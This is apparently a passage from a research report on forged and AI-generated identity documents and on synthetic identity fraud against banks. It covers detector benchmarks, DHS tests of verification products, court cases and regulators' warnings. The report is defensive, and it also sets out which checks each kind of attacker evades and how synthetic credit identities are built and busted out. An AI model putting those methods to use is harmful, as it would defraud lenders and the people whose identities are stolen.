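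These tests score detectors only on altered images, so they measure whether a detector can find the changed digits in a document already known to be forged. They leave out the false reject rate, which a lender would need to know first. Some test sets are also small. The one for price changes on photographed receipts has 35 forgeries.

### Documents that AI generates or edits as files

Some forgers may generate a whole document instead of changing one number. Scam AI's GPT4o-Receipt collection contains 935 fully synthetic receipts from 159 merchant categories. In principle, a complete fake gives a detector more evidence, since the model generated every part of the image. *Beyond Natural Images* (Fu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether detectors take advantage of this.

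One study ran a controlled comparison with 545 photographs of documents and 545 photographs of other subjects. It passed both groups through the same image generators, then set each detector to refuse 5% of the genuine images. The strongest detector caught 73% of the AI versions of ordinary photographs but only 59% of the AI versions of documents, a false accept rate of 41% for documents. Since the generators and settings were the same, the difference must come from the subject matter.

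Blank areas of the page caused much of the detectors' difficulty. Detectors commonly examine a crop from the centre of the image, which in a document may be mostly background. Fu and colleagues found that the strongest detector caught 45% of the fakes when given areas without text and 63% when given areas with dense text. The generators' errors seem to collect around the sharp edges of letters.

Fu and colleagues then assembled a larger benchmark, AIGDoc, with about 27,000 AI images from 13 generation and editing models, including GPT-Image-2 and Google's Nano-Banana-2. Half the images in each test set are genuine, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy. The best of nine existing detectors averaged 70.2%. Fu and colleagues also trained their own detector, which averaged 69.5% when it examined the centre of each image, 79.1% when it examined the densest text, and 85.3% after they trained it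 on 46,000 documents and AI reconstructions of them.

Documents that began as digital files were the hardest to classify. On files edited with Nano-Banana-2, the improved detector scored exactly 50%. On files edited with Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Edit, it scored 65.6%, and the detector that had done best in the controlled comparison scored 23.9%. A score that low means it misjudged more than half of the genuine files and more than half of the edited ones. Its training on camera images had evidently led it to treat clean digital files as suspicious. This is probably the most important of these results for lenders, since customers often download their bank statements and payslips as files.

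### Checking whether the numbers agree

A forged document with no visible flaws may still contain contradictions in its text. Zeng, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DocShield*, trained a model to check an image for visual flaws and its text for contradictions, and to weigh both. In their main example, a forged baseball card gives a batting average of .381, but the hits and attempts printed on it work out to .281. It also lists the player as born in 1987 and starting his professional career in 1992. The altered statistics look flawless, so a purely visual detector would miss them.

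The same reasoning applies to a payslip, where gross pay less deductions should equal net pay and the year-to-date total should match the month. A check like this works best against forgers who change only one figure. Those who generate the whole document can make the sums agree, and a contradiction can also be a payroll clerk's honest mistake. On one public set of altered text, the model's combined score for detecting, locating and explaining forgeries was 23.4% better than GPT-4o's. *Beyond Natural Images* and *DocShield* both test software. *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (2026) tests professionals, so it belongs with the evidence on human reviewers.

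### Limits of the laboratory tests

Many of these studies lag behind the technology. Zhao and colleagues say that all eight of their datasets predate generative editing, although FantasyID contains AI face swaps and text. In *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, a review of image generators available in October 2026, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) list GPT Image 2.5 and Qwen-Image 3.0 Pro, which none of the tests above used. They note that shared tests are still needed to check the makers' claims of better lettering and editing and to compare the models' reliability.

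The detectors are ageing too, so it is hard to say which way this biases the results. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, the general-purpose models in the identity-card test, now have successors. These may well detect forgeries better, since GPT-5 already had the lowest overall error in that test without any special training. However, the company page *Access Scam.AI Research Dataset* lists a paper whose title reports that GPT-Image-2 cannot recognise documents it faked itself, which is some evidence against relying on better general models.

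That page also shows that few groups produce this evidence, since it lists both AIForge-Doc and DocForge-Bench as work of Scam AI's research group. The company has a commercial interest in showing that free detectors fail. The AIGDoc results are therefore especially useful, because Fu and colleagues work at Chinese universities and the technology company Baidu, and they found the same kind of failures with different documents and detectors.

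The most serious omission from these tests is a forger who learns from rejection. In all of them, the researchers made the forgeries first and then ran the detectors once. The DeepID challenge came closest to including such a forger, because some of its forgeries used blending to hide the edges of small text edits. Das and colleagues report that no team's entry could locate those edits much better than chance. The tests also restrict the defender, who has to judge a single image without checking with the issuer or seeing the payment history or data about the device.

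A lender should expect the improved detector's accuracy to be closer to the 50% it scored on its weakest category than to its 85.3% average. The average would apply if attempts were spread evenly across the test sets, but a forger can keep using whatever gets through.

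## Tests of commercial identity checks and of human reviewers

Banks usually buy their document checks from specialist vendors, which can train software on far more genuine documents than academic researchers can obtain. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested such products in its Remote Identity Validation Rally, held at a test facility in Maryland. The rally had separate tracks for the document check, the selfie match and the liveness check.

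### Seven document checks

In the document track, products from seven vendors judged whether US state identity documents were genuine. *Inside DHS's RIVR* (Singal, 2026) describes a test that used real and counterfeit documents and smartphone images, and measured the errors independently.

Accounts of the test's scale differ. Microblink (2026), one of the seven vendors, reports more than 2,000 genuine documents from 23 states and Washington DC, along with thousands of fakes. Microblink's *Separating Signal from Noise* dates the testing to between July 2025 and January 2026 and gives 24 states, presumably counting the capital as one. Biometric Update named only Maryland and California. Those two probably belong to the selfie track, which used documents from two issuing states according to Shufti, a vendor that took part in it. Microblink's count is therefore the better one for the document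 track.

DHS set a 10% threshold for each kind of error and a stricter goal. It identified the products only by code numbers. The table combines the figures from Biometric Update and Microblink.

| Product | Forgeries passed | Genuine documents refused | Documents the software failed to process |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 6 | 0.88% | 3.15% | 0% |
| No. 3 | just under 5.7% | over 10% | over 10% |
| No. 5 | 13.79% | 0.6% | 0.03% |
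| No. 4 | over 10% | over 97% | within the threshold |
| The other three | over 10% for all three | over 10% for two of them | within the threshold |

Only No. 6 met the thresholds for both false accepts and false rejects. Five products missed the threshold for false accepts, four missed the one for false rejects, and three of these missed both. Changing the cut-off could not have made those three pass, because lowering one error rate would have raised the other. No. 5 might have passed with a stricter cut-off, because it rejected so few genuine documents that it had room to reject more.

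No. 4 did worse than chance, accepting fewer than 3% of the genuine documents and more than 10% of the fakes. A fake was thus over three times as likely as a real licence to pass. If 1% of a bank's applicants submitted forgeries, forgers would make up more than 3% of the people the product accepted. An overly strict cut-off cannot explain the test result, because it would have kept out the fakes too. The software must have been reacting to something that the genuine cards had and many of the fakes lacked.

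A bank cannot look up its own supplier in these results unless the supplier reveals its number, and vendors with poor results have little reason to do so. Vendors' own summaries may also differ from the reported results. Incode, the vendor of No. 5, states that its software identified fraudulent documents at the rates the programme's goals required, but Biometric Update reports a false accept rate of 13.79% for it, which is too high to meet even the looser threshold.

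DHS had run a similar exercise earlier, the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration. According to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*, DHS tested 12 document-checking products on 1,000 genuine cards and 1,000 fakes, and their accuracy varied with the issuing state and the phone used. DHS did not release the detailed results, but it recommended that buyers choose products with error rates below 10%. Biometric Update reports that this limit is now part of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US government's technical standard for verifying identity online. The limit is lenient, because at $15 a document, a forger would spend about $150 for each fake accepted by a product that just met it.

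### Where the fakes came from

The fakes in the 2025 rally came from a forensic laboratory at Homeland Security Investigations, a law-enforcement arm of DHS. Its examiners have better equipment than a bank does. Writing from the same laboratory, Cox (2013) reported in *Detecting Altered and Counterfeit Travel and Identity Documents* that forgers' methods had made advanced instruments vital for detection. Microblink reports that testers also validated the rally's documents with multispectral tools, which examine a document under different wavelengths of light. The seven products had only phone photographs.

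The rally did not specifically measure performance on AI-made images. Software can examine a counterfeit card's surface and printing in a photograph. Someone who uses an AI image may never print it, so software would have to look for the pattern of a screen or the marks of an editing program instead. A product's false accept rate on such images could be higher or lower than in the rally, so the costs worked out earlier for cheap online fakes are only approximate. Kimery (2026), in *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*, reports that DHS is now extending the programme to cover AI-made images. The document track also left out payslips, bank statements and company papers.

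### What the selfie match can and cannot stop

The vendors did much better at comparing faces. The selfie track had 16 vendors and 1,632 volunteers, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Ten of the 16 products met every threshold and five met the stricter goals, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. DHS scored each product on its worst result across phones and issuing states, so these figures are conservative. Some of the weaker products failed before comparing faces because they could not properly crop the face from the document.

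The earlier DHS exercise had found the same weakness, with 55% of errors arising while the software extracted the face from the document. Face comparison was strong. According to Biometric Update, ten of 16 products rejected random impostors more than 99.99% of the time. Impostors who shared their victim's demographic characteristics succeeded ten times as often. At that rate, a product that passes one random impostor in 10,000 would still pass only about one matched impostor in 1,000. Someone who can choose among many stolen licences can look for an even closer resemblance. Paravision's *Only Vendor to Meet All Goals, Including Resistance to Look-Alike Fraud* presents resistance to look-alikes as what set its product apart in the 2025 rally.

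None of this helps against a forged licence that carries the attacker's own photograph. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) describes the face match as only comparing the applicant with the document's photograph, so the attacker passes it. He also passes the liveness check, because he is alive and in front of the camera. The table shows which check each kind of attacker has to get past.

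| What the attacker presents | Document check | Selfie match | Liveness check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forged licence with his own photograph | Can stop him | Passes him | Passes him |
| A victim's genuine licence and his own face | Passes the licence | Can stop him | Passes him |
| A victim's genuine licence and a picture or mask of the victim | Passes the licence | Usually passes him | Can stop him |
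| A front person with her own licence | Passes the licence | Passes her | Passes her |

Each of the first three attackers faces only one real obstacle. For the forger, it is the check that did worst in the rally. The other two checks refuse him no more often than they refuse an honest customer.

Honest customers, however, have to pass all three checks. Suppose a bank combines the best document check, which refuses 3.15% of genuine documents, with a face match that refuses 1% of genuine customers and a liveness check that refuses 6%. If the errors are independent, about 10% of honest applicants fail at least one check on their first attempt. Adding the face match and liveness check reduces the success rate of a forger who uses his own photograph only from 0.88% to about 0.82%.

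### Liveness checks

An active liveness check asks the user to do something, such as blink or turn their head, while a passive check analyses an ordinary picture or video. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* covers six active and 12 passive products in the 2025 rally. Only three of the active products and one of the passive products met the threshold for stopping attacks.

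The best products let through few or no attacks. One active check let none through, but it refused 6% of genuine users and took about 18 seconds. Paravision's passive check accepted 1.7% of attacks, refused fewer than 0.5% of genuine users and took 2.3 seconds. The tests used presentation attacks, so they don't show how well the products would detect injected video.

In the earlier exercise, products rejected genuine users more often, and the median active product passed them only 85% of the time. Active checks failed 9% of people aged 18 to 45 and 20% of those aged 46 or over. Two active and two passive products stopped every attack, while one product missed 88% of the attacks that used screens and printed pictures.

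Conditions at home are also worse than those in a test facility. Howard and colleagues, who work at the contractor SAIC and at DHS, photographed 634 paid volunteers on three phone models and ran the images through nine commercial passive checks. The vendors had set their products beforehand to refuse about 1% of genuine users. With office lighting and a staff member guiding each volunteer, seven of the nine products kept refusals below 3% on every phone. That number fell to four when volunteers followed on-screen instructions by themselves, and to one in near darkness.

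One product refused almost nobody in office light, but in near darkness it refused 66% of volunteers photographed with an iPhone 14 and 4% of those photographed with a Samsung Galaxy S22. Howard and colleagues estimate that a typical product would refuse 1.4% of genuine users in office light, 2.8% when users take their own selfies and 5.4% in near darkness. They did not test attacks, but a vendor that loosens its cut-off so that customers can apply in dim light will also let more attacks through.

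### Clerks and loan reviewers

A person often decides when software cannot, and some of the evidence on human review predates generative AI. The Document Security Alliance's *ID Counterfeiters Continue to Find a Ready Market for their Products* (2024) reports that undercover investigators from the US Government Accountability Office obtained driving licences in three states in 2012 because the clerks did not recognise the fraud.

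*Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* tested people on recent forgeries. The researchers began with 47 genuine PDF files that banks, brokerages, card issuers, employers and payroll providers had issued to the first author. AI agents then used a PDF editing tool to replace the name, address and identifying numbers with those of three fictional applicants. They kept every amount, date and balance, as well as the issuer's fonts and layout. This produced 134 forged files, including bank statements, payslips and tax forms.

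Three freelancers, all former underwriters or loan processors, each received one applicant's files. The researchers asked them to do an ordinary review and note any problems, including doubts about authenticity, but did not tell them that anything had been altered. The reviewers judged 132 files, marking 115 as clear, 15 as suspicious and two as lacking enough information.

The researchers compared each concern with the genuine originals. In 14 judgements, or 10.6%, a concern traced to an actual edit. All 14 involved mismatched numbers, such as an account number that differed between two parts of a statement or a taxpayer number that differed between forms. No reviewer identified an edit by its appearance. Reviewers complained of cropped-looking transactions and uneven backgrounds on seven savings statements, but the genuine statements looked the same. They also questioned a large transfer,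 an empty account and some very small tax amounts, all of which were real.

The editing process accidentally introduced the mismatched numbers, and the researchers knowingly left them in. The location of the mismatch affected how often reviewers reported a concern that traced to an edit.

| Mismatched numbers | Files reviewed | Files with a concern that traced to an edit |
|---|---|---|
| Within the file | 23 | 9 (39%) |
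| Only between files | 78 | 5 (6%) |
| None found | 31 | 0 |

Reviewers did poorly at comparing one document with another, a tedious task that software does well. A program that compared account and taxpayer numbers across an application might have flagged up to 101 of the 132 files. It would also have flagged some honest applicants, because people can have several accounts and issuers mask numbers in different ways. A forger who used the same replacement number throughout would defeat it. Reviewers might have found other reasons to suspect a fully consistent set of documents, but the researchers did not test one.

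The 10.6% figure is weak evidence of how loan reviewers perform in general. Only three reviewers took part, and each saw different files, so a reviewer's skill cannot be separated from the difficulty of their files. The 132 judgements are not independent, because the same mismatch can appear throughout a series of statements. Reviewers were paid $25 or $30 for a task advertised as taking one to three hours, or between one and about four minutes per file. One reviewer reported labelling mistakes and submitted a corrected sheet, which changed 18 judgements from suspicious to clear.

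The experiment included no genuine files, so its false reject rate is unknown, though the complaints about real transactions suggest that it would not have been zero. The rate per file also does not show how many of the three fictional applicants would have obtained a loan. A lender decides on an applicant, and a single mismatched taxpayer number could be enough to prompt a call to the employer, so reviewers could miss nine in ten forged files and still stop the applicant.

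The researchers also have an interest in the outcome. The paper's ethics statement describes them as employees of Scam AI, the detection company behind several of the laboratory tests, although a note on the first page says that some are independent. The first author alone decided which concerns were due to an edit. The finding that the documents' appearance did not reveal the edits is still plausible, because the edited files kept the issuer's own design and the reviewers had no originals for comparison.

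The researchers cite wider evidence on human judgement from experiments with manipulated photographs, deepfakes and other AI-generated media. They caution that the tasks and participants differ too much from those in lending for the error rates to apply there. They also cite audit research on whether experience helps people detect fraud, and do not assume that years in the job make someone good at detecting it.

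### When a reviewer can overrule the software

Human review can make a strong automated check much weaker. Suppose 1,000 forgeries reach the best document product in the DHS rally, which passes about nine and stops the rest. If the bank's reviewers then clear one in ten of the forgeries it stopped, another 99 get through. The false accept rate of the whole process rises from 0.88% to 10.8%, which is above the DHS ceiling.

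Reviewers who know that software has flagged a document will presumably look more closely than the three freelancers, who had no warning. But most of the applicants they review are honest. In the earlier example with 1% forged applications, 3,119 of the 4,110 applicants this product refused were genuine, so a reviewer who approved everyone would be right about three quarters of the time. A bank can reduce the risk of approving forgeries by requiring reviewers to obtain evidence from outside the file, such as confirmation from the employer, before they overrule a refusal.

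## Criminal cases and official warnings

Criminal cases and official warnings show what forgers sold, how criminals opened accounts, and which part of the check failed to stop them. Unlike the tests described so far, they can't produce error rates, because failed applications seldom reach a court and the total number of attempts is therefore unknown.

### What OnlyFake sold

OnlyFake is the service behind the $15 price used earlier. Yurii Nazarenko, the Ukrainian who ran it, pleaded guilty in New York on 26 February 2026 to conspiracy to commit fraud with identification documents. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty* describes a website where customers could generate driving licences for all 50 US states, US passports, Social Security cards and passports of about 56 other countries. They could choose whether the image looked like a flat scan or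 a photograph of the document on a table. They paid in cryptocurrency and got discounts on packages of up to 1,000 documents.

Prosecutors say customers generated at least about 10,000 documents between 2021 and 2024, and Nazarenko agreed to forfeit $1.2 million as the proceeds. At $15 each, 10,000 documents would have brought in $150,000, an eighth of that sum. Either customers generated far more than the minimum, or some of the money came from other sales, such as the editable templates that Nazarenko sold before he automated the business.

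The offence carries a maximum of 15 years in prison. In June 2026 the judge sentenced Nazarenko to the year already spent in custody, according to Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail*. Prosecutors dropped the other six counts, according to *Украинский мошенник попросил суд в США выслать его в Молдавию или Румынию* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti based on court filings.

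### Whether the images passed real checks

The plea establishes that Nazarenko sold the images. Prosecutors said the images let people get round KYC checks, but their announcement identified no bank that accepted one and no customer who used one. Frank on Fraud's *OnlyFake Boss Arrested For Creating 10,000 Fake Digital IDs* reports that undercover FBI agents bought five documents in May and June 2024. These purchases prove that the service delivered what it advertised, but not that a bank accepted its documents or that other customers used them.

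The best evidence that a generated image has passed an identity check comes from a journalist. In February 2024, 404 Media generated two documents and used one of them, a British passport, to pass the identity check of OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange. OKX accepted as genuine a passport that no authority had issued, so it could learn nothing from the passport about who the applicant was.

Frank on Fraud reports that the passport passed on the first try. The best product in the DHS rally had a false accept rate of 0.88%, so a first attempt against a check that strict would succeed less than 1% of the time. This suggests the exchange's check was weaker, but one success can't show whether it passes 20% of forgeries or 90%. A reporter would also have had less reason to publish a failed attempt.

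A supplier of the exchange's identity checks blamed the exchange's own infrastructure, according to Biometric Update. Antipov (2026) recounts in *Из квартиры дедушки в поле зрения ООН* that former employees told 404 Media the exchange has since tightened its checks. The test is therefore weak evidence about its current checks.

Antipov also describes a letter that a United Nations panel of experts sent Nazarenko that same month. The panel believed that North Korean IT workers had used OnlyFake documents to register with freelance marketplaces and payment services under false names. Nazarenko refused to give the panel the information it asked for. If the panel was right, some of the images passed checks at several kinds of business. The claim was not part of the plea.

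Nazarenko himself cashed out his cryptocurrency through an exchange account in his own name. KYC checks are meant to create links like this between a person and a payment, whether or not this one helped the FBI find him.

### Templates did most of the work

OnlyFake advertised "neural networks", and Law360 calls it an AI-driven website, but the Department of Justice did not mention AI when it announced the plea. The difference matters because the case is often used as an example of how generative AI has affected identity checks.

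Indra (2025), in *Chasing OnlyFake*, traced the operator's posts across more than 35 internet forums. Indra works for Resistant AI, the detection company that had already doubted the AI claims. The earliest posts, from 2021, advertise an ordinary shop selling templates for passports, driving licences and utility bills, which buyers filled in themselves. The operator adopted the name OnlyFake in 2022. A new version in 2023 could fill in hundreds of documents from a spreadsheet and generate portraits and signatures. Indra concluded that AI was probably mainly a marketing hook. Resistant AI describes the finished image as layers of text, portrait, signature and hologram placed over a standard card.

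Nazarenko has since given his own account to the journalist Joseph Cox (2026), in *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin*. He began by editing scans by hand in Photoshop, and one good forgery could take him a week. He then made reusable templates, built a website that filled them in automatically, and added generative AI once it became widely available. According to Antipov's summary, AI supplied the faces and backgrounds. Nazarenko's account agrees with Indra's, which is reassuring because Indra's employer sells software that detects forgeries, while Nazarenko no longer had a product to advertise.

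The low price therefore came mostly from automation. Making a template took a week of skilled work, and each copy after that cost almost nothing. Generative AI was used more narrowly, to give each document its own face so that the copies looked less alike. A detector that looked only for AI-generated pixels would have found them in the portrait, signature and background, but most of the card came from a conventional image file. Comparing applications with each other, as in the Canadian study described earlier, would be more promising.

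### A market in ready-made documents

The online marketplace VerifTools offered fake driving licences for all 50 US states and documents from several other countries for as little as $9, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Government Seizes Online Marketplaces Selling Fraudulent Identity Documents*. Customers uploaded a photograph, typed in false details and received an image of a card, according to teiss. The FBI began investigating in August 2022, when it discovered a scheme to get into cryptocurrency accounts with stolen identity information. In August 2025 the FBI seized two domains and a blog, and Dutch police seized two physical and 21 virtual servers in Amsterdam, according to SecurityWeek.

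TechTreek sold templates that customers completed themselves. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Man Charged with Operating Online Marketplaces Selling Fraudulent Montana Driver’s Licenses*, US prosecutors charged its alleged operator, Zahid Hasan of Dhaka, in December 2025. He is presumed innocent.

| Seller | Price | Money that authorities linked to the seller | What the authorities did |
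|---|---|---|---|
| OnlyFake | $15 a document, or $1.50 in bulk | $1.2 million | Convicted the operator, who served a year |
| VerifTools | From $9 a document | $6.4 million (FBI); at least €1.3 million (Dutch police) | Seized domains and servers |
| TechTreek | $9.37 to $14.05 a template | More than $2.9 million | Charged the alleged operator and seized domains |

The seller that advertised AI charged about the same for single items as the one that sold plain templates, which is further evidence that AI did not make them cheap. The trade is also older than current AI tools. Two men in Karachi sold digital images of false identity documents from at least 2011, according to the indictment summarised by the U.S. Department of Justice. Their business, SecondEye, advertised to people who wanted accounts at banks, payment processors and social media sites.

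TechTreek allegedly had a little over 1,400 customers in four years, who spent an average of about $2,000 each. At $12 per template, that would buy about 170 templates, far more than one person needs to open an account for private use. Many of the buyers must have been running businesses, either reselling documents or opening accounts in quantity. A few very large customers could account for most of the total, and some of the money may have come from other products. Even so, people who spend thousands of dollars on a forger's templates presumably find that some of the forgeries are accepted.

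The two estimates for VerifTools differ by several million dollars, and neither includes the number of documents sold. If every document had sold at the minimum price, $6.4 million would correspond to about 700,000 documents. Sales figures also don't show how many documents were submitted to banks' identity checks or what the results were.

Resistant AI estimates that hundreds, if not thousands, of sites offer comparable services. Fake video took longer to become a reliable product. The security firm Intel 471 judged some of the criminal offers immature and visibly flawed, though it expected them to improve.

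### Forty-seven accounts at ABN AMRO

In March 2026 prosecutors told an Amsterdam court that a man had opened 46 accounts at the Dutch bank ABN AMRO in other people's names. The bank asked applicants to photograph an identity document and take a selfie. He submitted other people's documents with doctored images of his own face, according to DutchNews.nl's *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026). He had found some of the documents on social media. Others came from people who answered an advertisement for a flat in Amsterdam and sent a copy of their identity document when asked to verify themselves.

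He denied knowing about the deepfakes. He told the court that he had photographed himself for a job making AI-generated TikTok videos and that somebody else had made the images by controlling his computer remotely. Investigators had found several of the photographs and documents on his phone, and he had transferred money to some of the accounts. On 17 June 2026 the court convicted him, counting 47 accounts, and sentenced him to 30 months in prison, six of them suspended, according to the broadcaster NOS in Drimble's *2,5 jaar cel voor man die foto´s vervalste om bankrekeningen te openen* (2026).

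By this account, the documents were genuine and the details on them were true, so a perfect forgery detector would have made no difference. The bank was wrong to accept that the documents belonged to the person presenting them. It was therefore also wrong about who controlled the accounts, because the people named on them were not the ones using them. A price of $15 would have mattered little to someone who could collect genuine documents for the cost of an advertisement.

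Some of the documents may not have been genuine. *Almeerder (38) langer vast voor oplichting bank*, from the regional broadcaster Omroep Flevoland, reports that a second suspect, arrested on 28 October, is accused of forging identity documents and defrauding a bank. It does not name the bank, but says a co-suspect was sentenced to two and a half years in June, which matches the ABN AMRO verdict. According to the report, the bank went to the police in May 2025 after finding an account opened with a false identity document. If the two men altered some of the copies, the bank also failed to notice the alterations.

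One application combined a woman's identity document with a man's face, which led ABN AMRO to investigate and uncover the rest of the fraud. By then the scheme had gone on for months, and criminals had used accounts for bank-helpdesk fraud, in which a caller pretends to work for the victim's bank, according to Drimble's *Man opende 47 bankrekeningen bij ABN Amro met deepfake-foto's van slachtoffers* (2026).

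The verdict is good evidence that one man could defeat this check many times with altered pictures, and of how he did it. It doesn't show how strong the check was overall, because a prosecutor has to prove the accounts that exist and has little reason to count unsuccessful applications. The trial over these 47 accounts would have been much the same if he had made 50 applications, meaning the check failed 94% of the time, or 5,000, meaning it stopped more than 99% of them.

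The court ordered the man to pay the bank a little over €13,000 in compensation, according to Drimble's *Celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes* (2026). That is roughly €280 per account, but it doesn't measure what the victims of the helpdesk fraud lost or what an account was worth to the people who used it.

### The passport made with ChatGPT

In April 2025 Borys Musielak, a Polish investor, published an image of a replica of his own passport that he had made with ChatGPT. He said it had taken him five minutes and that most automated KYC checks would probably accept it. Someone with no training in forgery could now do in minutes what had once taken Nazarenko days. Entrust also made identity documents with ChatGPT and judged that they could fool an untrained person.

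Musielak's claim about automated checks was a prediction. Unlike the document in 404 Media's test, his copy had not been put through a check. He had also chosen the easiest kind of forgery. The name, number and photograph were his own, so a search for his details would have found a real person, and a selfie would have matched. A fraudster has to invent or steal these details and then get past the selfie match. The copy had no chip, so a check that reads passport chips would have rejected it. Like 404 Media's test, the demonstration concerned only whether a check can tell that an authority issued the document.

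Joinble's *AI-Generated Fake IDs*, an article on a vendor's blog, reports that OpenAI blocked similar requests within hours, but that people can run openly available image models without any such restriction. General image models produced fake documents in most attempts in the later audit described above, so the block either did not last or did not spread to other companies.

### What the authorities warned banks about

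Banks see many more fraud attempts than courts do, and in the United States they must file a suspicious activity report when they suspect a crime. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects these reports, used them in its *Alert on Fraud Schemes Involving Deepfake Media Targeting Financial Institutions*, published in November 2024. The alert described a rise in reports of suspected deepfakes from 2023 onwards. Criminals had altered or generated the images on identity documents, combined them with stolen or invented personal details, and opened accounts to receive the proceeds of other frauds.

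The alert lists nine warning signs. Several concern the pictures, such as a photograph that does not fit the customer's date of birth, identity documents that contradict one another, or a face that also appears in an online gallery of AI-generated portraits. Others need no judgement about an image at all. They include:

- a customer who uses third-party webcam software during a live check, or who tries to switch to another channel because of supposed technical problems;
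- a customer who refuses multifactor authentication;
- a device or location that does not match the identity documents;
- a new account with rapid payments, large sums going to gambling sites or cryptocurrency exchanges, or many rejected payments.

Signs in the pictures are likely to become outdated faster than signs in payment activity. A portrait from a public gallery was a useful clue when fraudsters took faces from such sites, but anyone can now generate a new face for each application. A sudden burst of payments looks the same however well the applicant forged the document, and the ABN AMRO accounts might well have shown one. A crude mismatch in the pictures exposed that case, and it would have been visible without any knowledge of deepfakes.

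The FBI followed in December 2024 with *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud*, which lists fake driving licences among the things criminals make with image generators. The notice is written for the public, and its advice to look for distorted hands or unrealistic eyes is of little use to a bank judging a passport photograph.

FinCEN reported an increase but did not state how many reports lay behind its alert. A rise from 20 reports to 40 would call for a different response than a rise from 2,000 to 4,000. Each report also records a bank's suspicion rather than a confirmed case. FinCEN noted that banks often found AI-made material only when they re-examined documents they had already accepted, so banks that never did this would have had less to report.

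The alert also asked banks to include a set phrase in any future report about deepfakes so that FinCEN could find those reports. The phrase makes later reports easier to count, but it makes comparisons with earlier years unreliable, because a rise after November 2024 could mean more deepfakes or just more banks using the phrase.

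## Statistics on synthetic identity fraud

FinCEN published no statistics with its alert, but credit bureaus and companies that sell fraud checks publish many. Much of what they count is synthetic identity fraud, which the Federal Reserve defines as combining personal details to "fabricate a person or entity" for dishonest gain. The Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud Defined* lists uses ranging from borrowing with no intention of repaying to money laundering. The borrowing schemes are the best documented, and they depend on a credit file.

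### Building a credit file for nobody

The Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019) describes how this fraud works in the United States, where lenders rely heavily on Social Security numbers. A fraudster combines the number of someone who does not use credit, often a child, with an invented name and date of birth and a post office box, then applies for a credit card. The lender asks a credit bureau, a company that keeps records of people's borrowing, for the applicant's history, finds none and usually refuses. But the enquiry leads the bureau to open a file, so even a refused application creates a credit record for the invented person.

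The fraudster keeps applying for credit as the invented person until a lender accepts him, sometimes one that specialises in risky borrowers. He then pays on time, and his limits rise over months or years. He can speed this up by paying a cardholder with a good record to add the invented person as an authorised user, which brings some of that record into the new credit file. ID Analytics, a fraud-analysis firm, estimated that fraudsters did this for nearly half of synthetic identities. If the Social Security number he uses belongs to a child, she may have to prove who she is years later, when she wants her first loan, because the credit bureau presumes that the first person to use a number is its owner.

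FiVerity (2021), a company that runs a network through which banks share data on fraudsters, described a typical case. The invented borrower has a credit score of 742, compared with an average of 698, and opens about five accounts soon after the first approval, each with an initial limit of about $12,000. After up to 18 months, the fraudster "busts out" by spending up to every limit and disappearing, taking $81,000 to $98,000. The five initial limits total only about $61,000, so either the limits grow or the fraudster spends some of the credit twice. According to the Federal Reserve, a fraudster can reuse credit by paying off the balance with a fake cheque, or by claiming identity theft to have the charges removed, and then running the account up again.

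The fraudster may need to forge a licence if a lender asks for one, but repayments build the credit file. A bank that compares the details with a credit agency will find a match, because the agency's file contains what the fraudster told earlier lenders. Cheap image generation therefore removes one of the smaller obstacles, but the fraudster must still wait months. Socure's *Fraudsters are Changing the Playbook* (2026), from a vendor of identity checks, reports that attacks begin 48 hours after an identity is created. That is plausible for a first application, or for a fraud that needs no credit history, but not for a bust-out that relies on months of repayments.

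### Why lenders write the loss off as bad debt

When the payments stop, the lender sees a customer with a good record who has run into financial trouble. The Federal Reserve's *Miscategorization of Synthetic Identity Fraud* compares how the default looks to personal bankruptcy, financial hardship or poor money management. Nobody complains, because the borrower does not exist and the child has no reason to check her credit file.

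Collections staff pursue the debt for a while, and then the lender writes it off. Some lenders record it as fraud and others as a credit loss, and many do not think it worth paying someone to investigate an account that has already defaulted. *Synthetic Identities Gain Power From the Trust Organizations Give Them*, from the credit bureau TransUnion, describes how, as a result, the fraud team never learns the outcome and the bank's credit models are trained on a wrong label. Models trained on such records will tend to treat the next invented borrower as an ordinary risk.

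The fraudster can also reuse the identity by telling the bureau that an identity thief ran up the unpaid debt. TransUnion's *H1 2026 Fraud Trends Report* (2026) shows that the written-off debt consumers had removed from their files in this way rose from $422 million at the end of 2023 to $2.2 billion two years later. Genuine victims of identity theft make the same request, so not all of this total is fraud. But TransUnion's *The New Plan to Combat Synthetic Identity Fraud* reports that 12.5% of accounts opened after such a removal went bad early, compared with 3.7% of similar accounts.

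### Attempts, detected cases, exposure and losses

Published figures on synthetic identity fraud measure different things, including attempts, detected cases and exposure. Suppose fraudsters file 1,000 credit applications under synthetic identities in a year. If lenders refuse 600 as suspected fraud and open 400 accounts with limits of $12,000 each, there are 1,000 attempts, 600 detected cases and $4.8 million of exposure, which is the credit the fraudsters could draw.

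If 100 of the accounts bust out, the losses are $1.2 million. Lenders that recognise only a quarter of that amount as fraud will record $300,000 as fraud and $900,000 as bad debt. Exposure falls to $3.6 million because the lenders close the emptied accounts, so exposure can fall while losses rise.

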